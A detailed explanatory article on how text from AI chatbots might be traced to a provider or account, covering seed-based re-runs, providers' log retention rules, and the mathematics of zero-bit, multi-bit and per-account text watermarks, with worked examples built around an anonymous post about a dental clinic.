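Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, found a way to check a text despite the rounding. They don't let the model write freely. They give it the prompt together with the text it supposedly wrote, and ask at each position which token the seed would have selected, given the words that actually came before. In the sampling method they studied, the selected token is the one with the highest value of

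ℓᵢ + T · gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, T is the temperature and gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines. A near-tie that goes the other way now produces one mismatch instead of spoiling everything after it.

With the right seed, more than 98% of tokens matched. If exactly 98% matched and the mismatches were independent, a free re-run would reproduce a whole 100-token passage only about 13% of the time, but the position-by-position check would still find about 98 matches. Under the half-bit assumption, a wrong seed would still match about 71 tokens out of 100, because often only one token makes sense, but that is easy to distinguish from 98.

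Their experiments broadly agree with this estimate. For two models with eight billion parameters, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a wrong seed reliably. A larger model running on a mixture of chips needed up to a few thousand. The clinic post would be long enough for the two smaller models. But Karvonen and colleagues designed the method to check whether companies are running the models they advertise. They did not test it on tracing text to a conversation or on the largest commercial models.

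Re-running the model can only confirm a suspected match, because it needs a candidate prompt. It also needs the same model version, the same settings and any hidden instructions the provider added. If the log already contains the output, comparing it with the post is simpler. A re-run would be most useful if someone suspected the provider of altering the log, since the recorded seed would not reproduce an invented output. Even then the passage must be long, because under the half-bit assumption a forger who could choose the seed would need only about 1,000 attempts to find one that produced a given 20-token text.

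Providers may not keep the data they would need for this. OpenAI keeps logs to detect abuse of its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models. It says these logs contain prompts, responses and information derived from them, but doesn't mention seeds.

### What the logs still contain

A search can find only what the provider has kept. OpenAI publishes retention rules for its API. Anthropic publishes separate rules for consumers (*How long do you store my data?*) and businesses (*How long do you store my organization's data?*). The main retention periods are similar at both companies.

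| Service | Usual retention of prompts and outputs | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons |
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features store content until the customer deletes it | Longer for legal or safety reasons; zero retention for approved customers |
| Claude for consumers | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged as breaking the rules; up to 5 years, without identifying details, if the user allows training |
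| Claude API | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged; zero retention by agreement |
| Claude for Work | Until the customer deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 2 years if flagged |

If the clinic's accuser used ChatGPT or Claude and didn't delete the chat, it could still be there a year later. If they deleted it on the day they posted, the lawyer has about a month to obtain it. A post written through the API would also usually disappear from the log within a month, even if nobody deleted it. Anthropic keeps flagged chats longer, but a complaint about a dentist probably wouldn't be flagged.

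A search of the copies that Anthropic keeps for training might find the passage, but the match would not lead to an account if the company has removed the identifying details properly. Anthropic also keeps the scores from its safety classifiers for up to seven years, but the scores don't contain the text of the conversation.

Courts can order AI providers to stop deleting conversations. In 2025, during a lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats and API content that it would normally have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts and outputs.

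"Zero retention" has exceptions. OpenAI's version covers only some features of the API, and the company keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material. OpenAI can also withdraw a customer's zero retention for particular models if it needs to investigate a severe risk, and can then store and review content that its classifiers flag.

Anthropic went further in June 2026 with *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which requires 30-day retention for the company's most capable models, even for business customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse is visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. When customers use these models through Amazon's or Google's cloud services, the stored data stays with that cloud company, so a search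 might need its help. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations, and the company logs all access.

Many businesses can't accept that kind of retention, and both companies have since worked on ways for customers to hold the data themselves. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the content in storage the customer controls, while automated checks look for patterns of misuse. OpenAI receives only the category and severity of an alert. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began letting business customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the programme, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, as a public beta.

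These arrangements change who can carry out a search. The provider's automated systems may still process the conversations, but the customer decides whether to share their wording with anyone. If the clinic post came from such a business's app, the lawyer would have to identify the business and then approach it.

If the accuser ran an open model privately, the only record of the conversation may be a chat history on their own computer. The lawyer would have to know who the accuser was before looking for it.

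## Watermarks that identify the provider

After a provider deletes a chat, it can no longer find the text by searching its logs. It can still detect a watermark, because the evidence is in the words themselves and the provider has to keep only the key.

The main methods for text all use the key in a similar way. At each step, a program combines the key with the last few tokens to calculate random-looking numbers for the possible next tokens, and these numbers influence the choice. Anyone with the text and the key can later recalculate the numbers and check whether the text fits them, without needing the model or the prompt. *Keyrings and TextOrca* (2026), a technical article from the French AI company Mistral, compares this to generating coin flips from a secret number. The flips look fair to everyone else, but someone who knows the number can replay them. An ordinary coin would match a run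 of 12 such flips only about once in 4,000 attempts.

### Green lists

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early scheme in 2023. The key and the preceding text divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the division changes at every step. The program adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's raw score for each green token, then converts the scores into probabilities. If the green tokens had a total probability of P before the bonus, a green token with probability p now has

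p′ = p·e^δ / (1 + (e^δ − 1)·P)

In the weather sentence from the first section, "overcast" and "grey" each had a probability of 0.4 and "windy" had 0.2. If only "overcast" is green and δ is 2, its probability rises to 0.83.

The detector recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. If a share γ of the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of T tokens should contain about γT of them. The z-score measures how far the actual count, g, is above that, in standard deviations:

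z = (g − γT) / √(T·γ·(1 − γ))

Suppose half the vocabulary is green and a 200-token passage contains 140 green tokens. An unmarked passage would contain about 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.07, so the z-score is 40/7.07, or about 5.7. Fewer than one in 100 million unmarked passages would score that high by chance. For a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is a z-score of 2.33, which requires 117 green tokens.

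The bonus makes the model somewhat less accurate. In the Newton example, "Mathematica" had a probability of 0.99 and a wrong word had 0.01. With δ at 2, the wrong word's probability rises to about 0.07 when it is green and "Mathematica" is red, and falls to about 0.001 when the colours are reversed. Averaged over the colour combinations, the model picks the wrong word 2.3% of the time instead of 1%. A smaller bonus causes fewer errors but makes the watermark weaker.

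### Replacing the random draw

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme in 2022 that avoids this cost. The key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a number R between 0 and 1. The program then picks the token with the highest value of

R^(1/p)

where p is the probability the model gave that token. With some invented values of R, the weather sentence would work out like this:

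| Word | p | R | R^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| grey | 0.4 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| windy | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

"Windy" has the largest R, but its low probability counts against it, and "grey" wins.

Over many draws, this rule picks each token exactly as often as ordinary sampling would. *TextSeal2* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, explains this as a race. Each token covers a random distance, −ln R, at a speed equal to its probability, p. The first to finish is the token with the highest R^(1/p). A token's chance of winning is its speed divided by the sum of all the speeds. Since the probabilities add up to 1, a token with a probability of 0.4 wins 40% of the time.

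The method is called Gumbel-max sampling because an equivalent version adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's score. Karvonen and colleagues used the same rule to check a re-run, but here the key and the preceding words determine the random numbers.

To test a text, the detector gives each token a score of −ln(1 − R). The scores average 1 in unmarked text and are usually higher in marked text, because tokens with a large R are more likely to be chosen. "Grey", for example, scores 1.9.

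### The tournament in SynthID-Text

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, chooses each token through a knockout tournament. It first draws several candidates at random according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token can enter more than once. The key and the preceding tokens determine whether each token gets a 0 or a 1 in each round. The candidate with the higher digit wins each match, and a random draw settles ties.

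Suppose the four entries are "overcast", "grey", "grey" and "windy". In the first round, "overcast" and "windy" have a 1 and "grey" has a 0, so "overcast" beats one "grey" and "windy" beats the other. In the final, "windy" has a 1 and "overcast" has a 0, so the model writes "windy".

DeepMind's published version has 30 rounds, which would take more than a billion entries. The program therefore calculates the effect of each round directly. If g is a word's digit and ḡ is the average digit of all the words, weighted by their probabilities, one round changes the word's probability from p to

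p′ = p·(1 + g − ḡ)

With the first-round digits above, ḡ is 0.6. The probability of "overcast" rises from 0.4 to 0.56 and that of "windy" from 0.2 to 0.28, while that of "grey" falls from 0.4 to 0.16. Some other digits would have made "grey" more likely. Over all possible digits, each word's average probability is exactly what it was before, so the wrong word in the Newton example would still come up 1% of the time.

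A simple detector averages the digits of the words in the text over every round. According to Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on an Oxford research group's blog, the z-score for n tokens and m rounds is

z = (ḡ − ½) / √(1/(4mn))

where ḡ is now the average over the whole text. For 200 tokens and 30 rounds, an average of 0.515 is enough to reach the 1% threshold. The shift can be this small because the detector is averaging 6,000 digits.

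### What stays the same, and for whom

These cancellations hold on average over all possible keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. The numbers also depend on the preceding words, so even with one key, a single text contains hundreds of nearly independent draws.

Repeated phrases can cause a watermark to change the probability of a whole response, even averaged over keys. If "the patient told me" appears twice, the key and the phrase produce the same random numbers both times, so the second choice of next word depends on the first. Sander and colleagues note that such repetition is common in code and long stretches of reasoning. A scheme can keep the response's average probability the same as without a watermark by using fresh random numbers whenever a phrase recurs.

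Aaronson, in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, argues that nearly every output was already a random pick from an enormous number of about equally good ones, which leaves plenty of room to choose one that fits the watermark's key. This is a strong answer to the worry that watermarking must make the writing worse.

The guarantee covers one response at a time. If a provider used plain Gumbel-max sampling with a single key, two people who sent the same prompt would get the same answer, because sampling would be deterministic. A long passage could then appear in several conversations, so a match in the log could lead to several accounts. Pressing "try again" would also return the same text, which would annoy users.

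SynthID-Text leaves some randomness in the choice of each token, though less with each extra round. Meta's first scheme, TextSeal, chose randomly between two keys for each token. This weakened the watermark because the detector had no record of which key was used and had to average the scores from both. Mistral's scheme picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request.

### Entropy and length

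A watermark can only affect a choice that is open. Under Aaronson's scheme, when two words are equally likely, the chosen word's average score rises from 1 to 1.5. A word with no alternative wins whatever its number is, so its average stays at 1 and it adds only noise. If a share f of the tokens are even choices between two words and the rest are forced, a marked text of n tokens has an average z-score of about

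z = 0.5·f·√n

With a quarter of the tokens open, 200 tokens give a z-score of about 1.8, which is below the 1% threshold. The average watermarked text would reach the threshold at about 350 tokens. If half the tokens were open, 90 tokens would be enough, and if only a tenth were open, about 2,200 would be needed. Halving the share of open tokens quadruples the required length.

A detector can reduce the noise by giving less weight to tokens that had almost no plausible alternatives. TextSeal has an option to do this by using a second language model to estimate how much choice there was for each token.

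The tournament has the same limit. In Anthropic's example of "2 + 2 =", nearly every entry would be "4", so the key would have almost no effect on which token wins.

### OpenAI's entropy budget

OpenAI's textGrain is designed to limit how much the watermark reduces the model's randomness. Li Xiang, the first author of its technical report, gave Fan an example. Suppose a model is equally likely to describe today's weather as "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the probability of "warm" to 0.7, and the other half lower it to 0.3. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain equally likely. Any one key makes the model favor one of them, but it can still write either.

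Entropy shows what this costs. An even choice between two words has one bit of entropy, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88, so the key has used up 0.12 bits. The entropy budget, β, caps the share that the key may use:

H before the key − average H after the key ≤ β·H before the key

The budget is a share of the entropy at each token, so it hardly affects the choice of a word that is already nearly certain. In Li's example the share is 12%, and two runs with the same key would pick the same word 58% of the time, compared with 50% for an unmarked model and 100% under Gumbel-max sampling.

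To use the budget efficiently, the program divides the vocabulary into blocks and uses the key to fill a table of random numbers, with a row for each block and several columns. It then matches blocks to columns so that high numbers are as likely as the budget allows. The key selects a column, and fresh randomness picks a block and a word from that block.

A weaker influence from the key makes the mark harder to find. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, studied texts in which only some of the marked tokens have survived editing. As the text's length n grows, the surviving share shrinks as n^(−p), and the model's uncertainty, meaning the total probability of all tokens except the most likely one, shrinks as n^(−q). Detection under Gumbel-max sampling is possible when 2p + q is below 1, while textGrain with a fixed number of columns requires p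 + q to be below ½.

The two limits are the same when the wording is free (q = 0) and diverge as it becomes more predictable. For example, suppose the most likely token in a 10,000-token text usually has a probability of about 97.5% (q = 0.4). Ignoring constants, about 6% of the marked tokens would have to survive under Gumbel-max sampling and about 40% under textGrain. The theorems describe what happens as texts grow ever longer, so these figures show the direction of the effect, not the rates a detector would achieve.

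Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain's weakness to its limited number of columns rather than its entropy budget. They constructed another scheme that uses the same amount of entropy and stays detectable where textGrain does not.

### What Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

Google, which has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, tested whether users noticed the watermark. It gave some of them watermarked answers, compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings over nearly 20 million responses, and found no statistically significant difference. In a smaller controlled study, people who compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers side by side also saw no difference in quality. The large test would have detected a general decline in quality, but it is less suited to detecting the loss of precision Gruber complains about, since few people give a thumbs-down because a synonym is slightly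 off.

Anthropic now lists 19 models that carry its version of SynthID-Text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. It warns that the watermark may be unreliable on six of the older models if a developer changes the temperature or either of two settings that limit which tokens the model considers. This is consistent with how the tournament works, because these settings can remove most of the choice between tokens, and at a temperature of zero the key has no random draw to control.

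Anthropic hasn't disclosed its watermark settings, as Blopig points out. Outsiders don't know how many rounds it uses, so they can't estimate Claude's detection rate from the published method. Some businesses can use Anthropic's detector to check their own Claude output.

OpenAI announced textGrain, its own watermark for text, in October 2026. It already used Google's SynthID for images and audio, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). textGrain is on by default only in the EU, and business customers elsewhere can choose to turn it on. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say which models those customers can turn it on for, or which conditions make ChatGPT text eligible. OpenAI also plans to offer the watermark through cloud partners and release the method as open source.

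OpenAI tested the watermark's effect on quality with its Astra model and found no meaningful drop on standard benchmarks. Li told Fan that the settings would need retuning for Chinese, because it differs so much from English in vocabulary and statistics.

For writing about psychology, OpenAI's detection rates were about 80% at 200 tokens and 95% at 400, with a 1% false-positive target. Rijo reports "substantially lower" detection for mathematics, where there is less choice of wording.

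In a separate test on 400-token texts, the detector found 92% of the texts before editing and 17% after synonyms had replaced a quarter of the words. The much-quoted 17% is therefore a drop from 92%, not from the 80% figure, which is for 200-token passages. The detector would probably find less than 17% of 200-token passages with the same share of words replaced.

OpenAI decides case by case who can use its detector. Besides the risk of errors, Li's reason for restricting access was that an open detector would help people remove the watermark.

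It is hard to tell which company's method is best, because each company ranks its own first or level with the best, and they used different texts and models. OpenAI says textGrain "matched or exceeded" the others it tested, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures. Meta's researchers tested several schemes on Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, with 200-token answers and a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. They adjusted the schemes so that the answers were equally varied. SynthID-Text and textGrain each detected 89% of the watermarked answers, and Meta's new TextSeal2 detected 91%, a difference within the margin of error. Mistral reports 91–95% for its own scheme on 256-token outputs, ahead of all three.

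Meta's test also shows that detection depends on how a provider runs its model. Many systems save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The replacements can lose the mark. Meta's researchers found that with speculative decoding, detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, while TextSeal2 stayed at 89%. OpenAI's own procedure for textGrain reached 84% detection, but each round of drafting produced about 5% fewer tokens. An outsider who doesn't know how Google, Anthropic or OpenAI runs its models can't tell whether the mark in their products is as strong as in a laboratory test.

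### Which model, and whose server

None of the three companies has announced a text watermark that identifies the model version. A match for Claude could therefore come from any of the 19 models, except older ones that Anthropic began marking only after the post was published.

The mathematics of watermarking also allows more specific marks. A provider could give each model version or each customer its own key, then check which key matches a text. It could do this privately, without changing what its public detector reports. A provider might do this to trace stolen outputs to a particular release.

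The watermark may also identify a company other than the one that has the records. Anthropic applies its mark in the model, so the text is marked even when the customer uses Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. If the clinic post came from an app on Amazon's service, a match would lead the lawyer to Anthropic, but Amazon or the company that runs the app might have any stored copy of the conversation.

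The lawyer would also have to check with each developer separately, because the companies use different keys and methods, and each detector recognises only its own company's mark.

### The invisible characters of 2025

In April 2025, Rumi, an education-software company, reported that two new ChatGPT models, o3 and o4-mini, were putting unusual characters into their longer answers. Many were narrow no-break spaces, which look much like ordinary spaces but have a different Unicode number. Rumi thought the characters might be a watermark. OpenAI told Rumi they were an accidental effect of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good answers.

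In *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, written a month before the EU's marking rules took effect in August 2026, Goedecke (2026) still suspected OpenAI and Anthropic of "quiet Unicode trickery". The watermarks the two companies have since announced don't use hidden characters.

Anyone can find a narrow no-break space without a key, with an editor that displays such characters. People also use it, because French typography puts one before certain punctuation marks. If the clinic post contained a few, they would be a weak hint that one of those 2025 models had written it. A search for OpenAI's watermark would neither confirm nor contradict that, because textGrain did not yet exist.

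## Watermarks that identify an account

The clinic's lawyer can trace the watermarks that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed only to a company. A watermark could also identify an account, either by encoding an account number (a multi-bit mark) or by using a separate key for each account.

An account number takes few bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible accounts, so 20 bits are enough for about a million and 30 bits for about a billion. Numbering the 180 million monthly ChatGPT users that Cohen and colleagues cited in 2024 would take 28 bits. But the detector has to read every bit correctly, because a number with one wrong bit may belong to someone else.

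### Writing an account number into the text

Qu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Multi-bit Watermarking for AI-generated Text*, hide a 20-bit number in 200 tokens. They use green lists like those in the previous section, but the lists now depend on the account number as well as the key. For account number 700,001, the scheme would work like this:

1. Split the number. In binary, 700,001 is 10101 01011 10011 00001. Read as ordinary numbers, these four groups of five bits are 21, 11, 19 and 1.
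2. Add error correction. A Reed–Solomon code, a type of code common in data storage, turns the four numbers into six. The original four are still recoverable if one of the six is wrong.
3. Assign the tokens. Before the model writes a token, the program uses the previous token to decide which of the six numbers the new one will help to carry.
4. Mark each token. The key, the previous token and the value of the assigned number determine which half of the vocabulary is green. The program adds a bonus to the green tokens' scores.
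5. Decode the text. The detector works out which of the six numbers each token carries, then tries all 32 possible values of that number. The value that makes the most tokens green wins.
6. Correct any error. The detector repairs the six numbers if one is wrong, reassembles the 20 bits and looks up the account.

The error correction works because the six numbers are points on a curve that the original four define. A special arithmetic keeps every value between 0 and 31. Any four of the points determine the curve. If one point is wrong, the other five still lie on the original curve, and no other curve of the same type passes through five of the six.

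Qu and colleagues illustrate the marking step with a smaller message and the words "Matt sat on the". The model's raw scores are 2.2 for "chair", 1.7 for "couch" and 1.0 for "floor". The word "the" determines which number the next token encodes. That number is 2, which puts "couch" and "floor" on the green list. A bonus of 2 raises the score for "couch" to 3.7, so the model writes "couch" instead of "chair". A different number would have produced a different green list.

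One such word is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over many words. In one example, each of the six numbers has 30 to 35 tokens, and 25 to 32 of them are green under the right value. Under a wrong value, only about half would be green.

Grouping the bits makes the scheme more reliable. An earlier method by Yoo and colleagues also used the previous token to assign each token, but to a single bit. Because some words are common, some bits received far more tokens than others. In an illustration with 16 bits and 200 tokens, one bit gets 23 tokens and another gets three. When the same bits are grouped in fours, each group gets between 48 and 56 tokens, and every token counts towards all four bits in its group.

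Larger groups take longer to decode. If all 20 bits were in one group, the detector would have to try about a million values, compared with 6 × 32 = 192 in this scheme.

### How often the right number comes out

Qu and colleagues recovered all 20 bits of the message from 97.6% of their 200-token texts, while Yoo and colleagues' method recovered them from 49.2%. An earlier method by Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues, in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), tries every possible message. This is more accurate but takes about eight hours for a 32-bit message, compared with 0.6 seconds for Qu and colleagues' detector.

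In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) found a faster way to search all the messages. They replace each account number with a much longer codeword and hide one bit of it in each token. The detector reads the bits and looks for the closest codeword in a stored list. With 24-bit account numbers and 200-bit codewords, any two codewords differ in at least 62 places, so the right one is still the closest even if the detector misreads 30 bits. Searching all 16.8 million codewords takes less than a tenth of a second.

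The table gives the share of 200-token texts from which each method recovered the whole message.

| Method | 16 bits | 20 bits | 24 bits | 32 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoo and colleagues | 73.6% | 49.2% | 30.4% | 8.4% |
| Qu and colleagues | 98.0% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.0% |
| Fernandez and colleagues | 99.6% | 99.2% | 98.0% | Too slow to test |
| Janas and colleagues | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | Too slow to test |

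Qu and colleagues also prove that their mark tolerates an average of 17 edits in a 200-token text, with at most a one-in-1,000 chance of a wrong result. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token. In their tests, they still recovered the full number from about 80% of texts after paraphrasing. Janas and colleagues' method handles deletions well, but inserting random words amounting to 10% of the tokens cut its success rate to just under 60%.

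These results depend on a very strong bonus. Both teams set it at 6, which multiplies a green token's odds against a red one by about 400, and had the model always pick the token with the highest score. In the Newton example, where "Mathematica" had a probability of 0.99 and a wrong word had 0.01, their raw scores differ by only 4.6. The model would therefore write the wrong word whenever it was green and "Mathematica" was red, or about a quarter of the time. Qu and colleagues found that marked texts were, on average, only slightly less predictable to another language model than unmarked ones, but occasional factual errors may barely change that average.

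The results also depend on the model. Those in the table come from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023 without the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Janas and colleagues also tested two small assistant models, whose results are a better guide to a commercial chatbot. These models offer less choice of wording. The version of the method that copes best with edits recovered 24 bits from 91% and 97% of their 200-token texts, but from only 62% and 76% of their 127-token texts.

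A multi-bit mark can also work without a bonus. One way to sample a token is to pick a random point on a line from 0 to 1, where each token occupies a stretch as long as its probability. *PURA* (2026) describes shifting this point by an amount that encodes part of the message. If the point moves past the end of the line, it wraps around to the start. The shifted point is just as random as the original, so every token keeps its probability.

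However, the shifts have to be large enough to change the words. Qu and colleagues calculated that an earlier, similar scheme, with 20 bits in 200 tokens, would give two accounts with neighbouring numbers identical text more than 99% of the time.

### Account numbers in unmarked text

Error correction turns a damaged set of numbers into a valid one, but it can also produce a valid set from a text that never had a watermark. In Qu and colleagues' scheme, six random numbers have about an 18% chance of being within one error of a valid set. A provider that relied on the decoder alone would therefore attribute nearly one in five human-written posts to an account.

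The provider first has to check whether the text is marked. Qu and colleagues do this by adding the winning green counts for the six numbers. The total needs its own threshold, because choosing the best of 32 values raises the green count even in unmarked text. In 200 unmarked tokens, a value chosen in advance would make about 100 green, but the winning values would make about 136 green, so the threshold of 117 from the previous section would flag almost every human text. In the marked example above, the total is about 175, so a threshold between 136 and 175 should work well if nobody has edited the text.

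A detector that treats a successful decoding as proof of a watermark can wrongly flag unmarked texts. In *Block-wise Codeword Embedding for Reliable Multi-bit Text Watermarking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) reproduced one such method, by Qu and colleagues, and their version flagged more than 90% of unmarked texts. They also report that adding a threshold to such a decoder makes it miss too many marked texts that have been edited.

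Their own scheme repeats the message in separate blocks of text. The detector takes a majority vote among the blocks, then checks whether each block contains what it should if the vote is right. When a tenth of the words were replaced by synonyms, the scheme detected 96.5% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged 2% of unmarked ones. Repeating the message leaves room for only a shorter one, and a 2% rate is still high when every false match points to an account.

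*Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (Fu and Russell, 2025) proposes using some tokens only to detect the watermark and the rest to identify the account. Detection then doesn't depend on picking the highest of many scores, but fewer tokens are left for the account number.

### One key per account

With a key for each account, the provider needs no message or error correction. It can use any zero-bit watermark and run the ordinary detector once per key. The trouble is the number of keys. If α is the false-positive rate for each key and N is the number of accounts, the expected number of innocent accounts that match is

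(N − 1) × α

If a provider tests a text against the keys of a million accounts, and each key has a false-positive rate of 1%, about 10,000 innocent accounts will match. To keep the chance of even one innocent match at about 1%, the provider would need a false-positive rate of one in 100 million for each key.

A stricter test needs a longer text. The next table shows how long an average marked text must be to reach the threshold when the chance of any innocent match is set at 1%. It uses the previous section's formula for Gumbel-max sampling, which assumes that some tokens are even choices between two words and the rest are forced.

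| Accounts checked | False-positive rate per key | Required z-score | Tokens if half are open choices | Tokens if a quarter are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 2.33 | 90 | 350 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 290 | 1,200 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion | 6.71 | 720 | 2,900 |

The required length grows slowly with the number of accounts, increasing by less than half from a million accounts to a billion. But the clinic post, at about 400 tokens, is too short for a search of a million accounts, even if half the tokens are open choices.

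The provider could choose the account with the highest score instead of listing everyone above a threshold. That would reduce 10,000 names to one, but it might be the wrong one. The best of a million wrong keys typically scores about 5 by luck, and the right key would also average 5 on the clinic post if half the post's tokens were open choices. In that case, the right account would have no better than an even chance of coming first.

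Very low false-positive rates are also hard to verify. Fernandez and colleagues found that, at low rates, the usual thresholds produce many more false positives than theory predicts. One reason is that the standard calculation assumes the scores follow a bell curve. For Gumbel-max scores on a 500-token text, a z-score of 5.61 comes up by chance about nine times in 100 million, while a bell curve predicts once. Repeated phrases cause more false positives because they reuse the same random-looking numbers. Fernandez and colleagues developed tests that account for these problems.

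Multi-bit marks have the same many-accounts problem, because a decoder that can return any of a million numbers is in effect comparing a million accounts. In Fernandez and colleagues' method, the message helps determine the green lists, much as a separate key would. Qu and colleagues could identify one of a million numbers from 200 tokens largely because they used a strong bonus. Their marked example has a z-score of 10.6, while Gumbel-max sampling with half the tokens open would average 3.5 at that length.

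An account-level mark is more useful when the provider can narrow the search or collect more text. If the lawyer had other evidence that limited the search to 1,000 accounts, the clinic post could be long enough. A romance scammer's bot might send a victim 5,000 tokens of messages. With a quarter of those tokens open, the average z-score would be about 8.8. That is enough to pick one account from a billion if the messages all come from the same account and nobody has reworded them.

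### Users who collude or prompt repeatedly

Cohen and colleagues designed a scheme to trace text even when several users combine their outputs. It can also detect whether a text is marked without testing every account's key, a process they consider too slow for routine use.

One scheme builds a multi-bit mark out of zero-bit ones. The provider creates two keys for each position in the account number, one for a 0 and one for a 1, so a 20-bit number needs 40 keys instead of one for each of about a million possible numbers. The model writes in blocks that are each long enough for a zero-bit mark to be detectable. For each block, the watermarking program picks a position at random and marks the block with the key for the account's bit at that position. The detector tries all 40 keys. If it finds the mark of the "1" key for the third position in any part of the text, the third bit is 1.

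If two users mix their blocks, the detector may read some bits from one user's number and some from the other's, and the result could be the number of an innocent third user. Cohen and colleagues prevent this with a fingerprinting code, a technique for tracing pirated copies.

Suppose a film distributor sends every reviewer a copy with a different combination of small changes to the scenes. Reviewers who splice their copies together can choose only between the versions they received, so a scene that is the same in all their copies stays the same in the splice. A fingerprinting code is a set of combinations designed so that the splice can still be traced to at least one of the reviewers who made it. The watermark uses bits in place of scenes, and each user gets a long codeword instead of a short account number.

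The provider chooses in advance how many colluders the code should withstand. If no more than that number take part and enough blocks survive, the scheme identifies at least one of them and no innocent users, except with negligible probability. It may not identify them all, because the final text might come entirely from one user.

Cohen and colleagues' guarantee also holds when a user chooses each prompt after seeing the previous answers, and the number of blocks it requires doesn't depend on how much the user has generated. Earlier proofs dealt with one answer to one prompt, but real users refine their requests and combine several answers. To illustrate the gap, Cohen and colleagues describe a watermark that meets the single-prompt definition but turns off whenever the prompt contains watermarked text. A user can remove this mark by pasting an answer back in and asking for another.

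The proof assumes that the underlying zero-bit watermark meets three conditions:

- Nobody without the key can distinguish marked from unmarked text with any practical amount of computing.
- The detector almost never finds a mark in text written without the key.
- One surviving block is enough for detection, even after repeated prompting.

Cohen and colleagues prove that a 2023 scheme by Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir meets the last condition, but only for blocks that survive word for word.

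The first condition is also demanding, and most text watermarks don't meet it. If users could tell which key had marked each block, they could keep only blocks that carry the same bit. Without this condition, Cohen and colleagues can guarantee tracing only if the final text contains nearly everything the model wrote for the colluders.

The scheme also needs a lot of text. Each block carries a random position, so some positions repeat before others appear. By Cohen and colleagues' formula, it takes about 150 blocks to be 99% sure of covering all 20 bits. If each block took 100 tokens, for example, that would be 15,000 tokens, nearly 40 times the length of the clinic post.

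Protecting against collusion takes far more bits. By the formula the paper gives for a well-known fingerprinting code, a million users and up to three colluders would require a codeword of more than 12,000 bits, before adding a safety margin. The paper also mentions a code that appears much more efficient, but doesn't calculate its length.

Qu and colleagues wrote their own version of the basic block method, without the protection against collusion, and tested it on 200-token texts. It recovered 20 bits from 78.4% of them, although the formal guarantee only covers much longer texts.

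Checking whether a text has any mark is fast, because the number of keys grows only with the length of the codeword. Finding the user takes longer, because existing fingerprinting codes require comparing the result with each user's codeword. A provider with a list of suspects could check only those users' codewords.

### Experiments with sixteen accounts

Aremu and colleagues tested a separate key for each of up to 16 "entities", which stood for accounts or organisations. They used twelve zero-bit methods, nine for text and three for images. The text came from Qwen2.5-14B, an open model. Every entity used the same prompts, so differences in subject matter could not reveal the source.

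An insider with all the keys ran the detector with each key and chose the entity with the highest score. If that score was below the key's threshold, the insider named nobody, which counted as a failure. With 16 entities and a 1% false-positive rate per key, the insider attributed at least 96% of outputs correctly for every method.

This success rate doesn't apply to a provider with millions of accounts. With 16 entities, the right key has to outscore only 15 others, and the highest score among those is typically about 1.7 by chance. Among a million wrong keys, it is about 5. Aremu and colleagues point out that a 1% rate for each key is not a 1% rate for the whole search, and that correlations between the keys' scores could affect larger searches.

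In this test, an outsider with neither the keys nor a detector tried to identify the source of texts watermarked with the green-list scheme of Kirchenbauer and colleagues. The outsider trained a classifier on texts whose source was known, then used it on new ones. With 100 labelled texts per entity, the classifier picked the right entity out of 16 for 11.3% of new texts, not far above the 6.25% expected from guessing. With 4,000 per entity, it was right 73.0% of the time, and its top three choices included the right entity 90.0% of the time. For one image watermark, accuracy was 91.0% with the same number of examples.

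Two controls show that the separate keys made this possible. When Aremu and colleagues removed the watermark or gave all the entities the same key, the classifier did about as well as guessing. A shared key therefore removes this clue, though real users' subjects or phrasing could still identify them.

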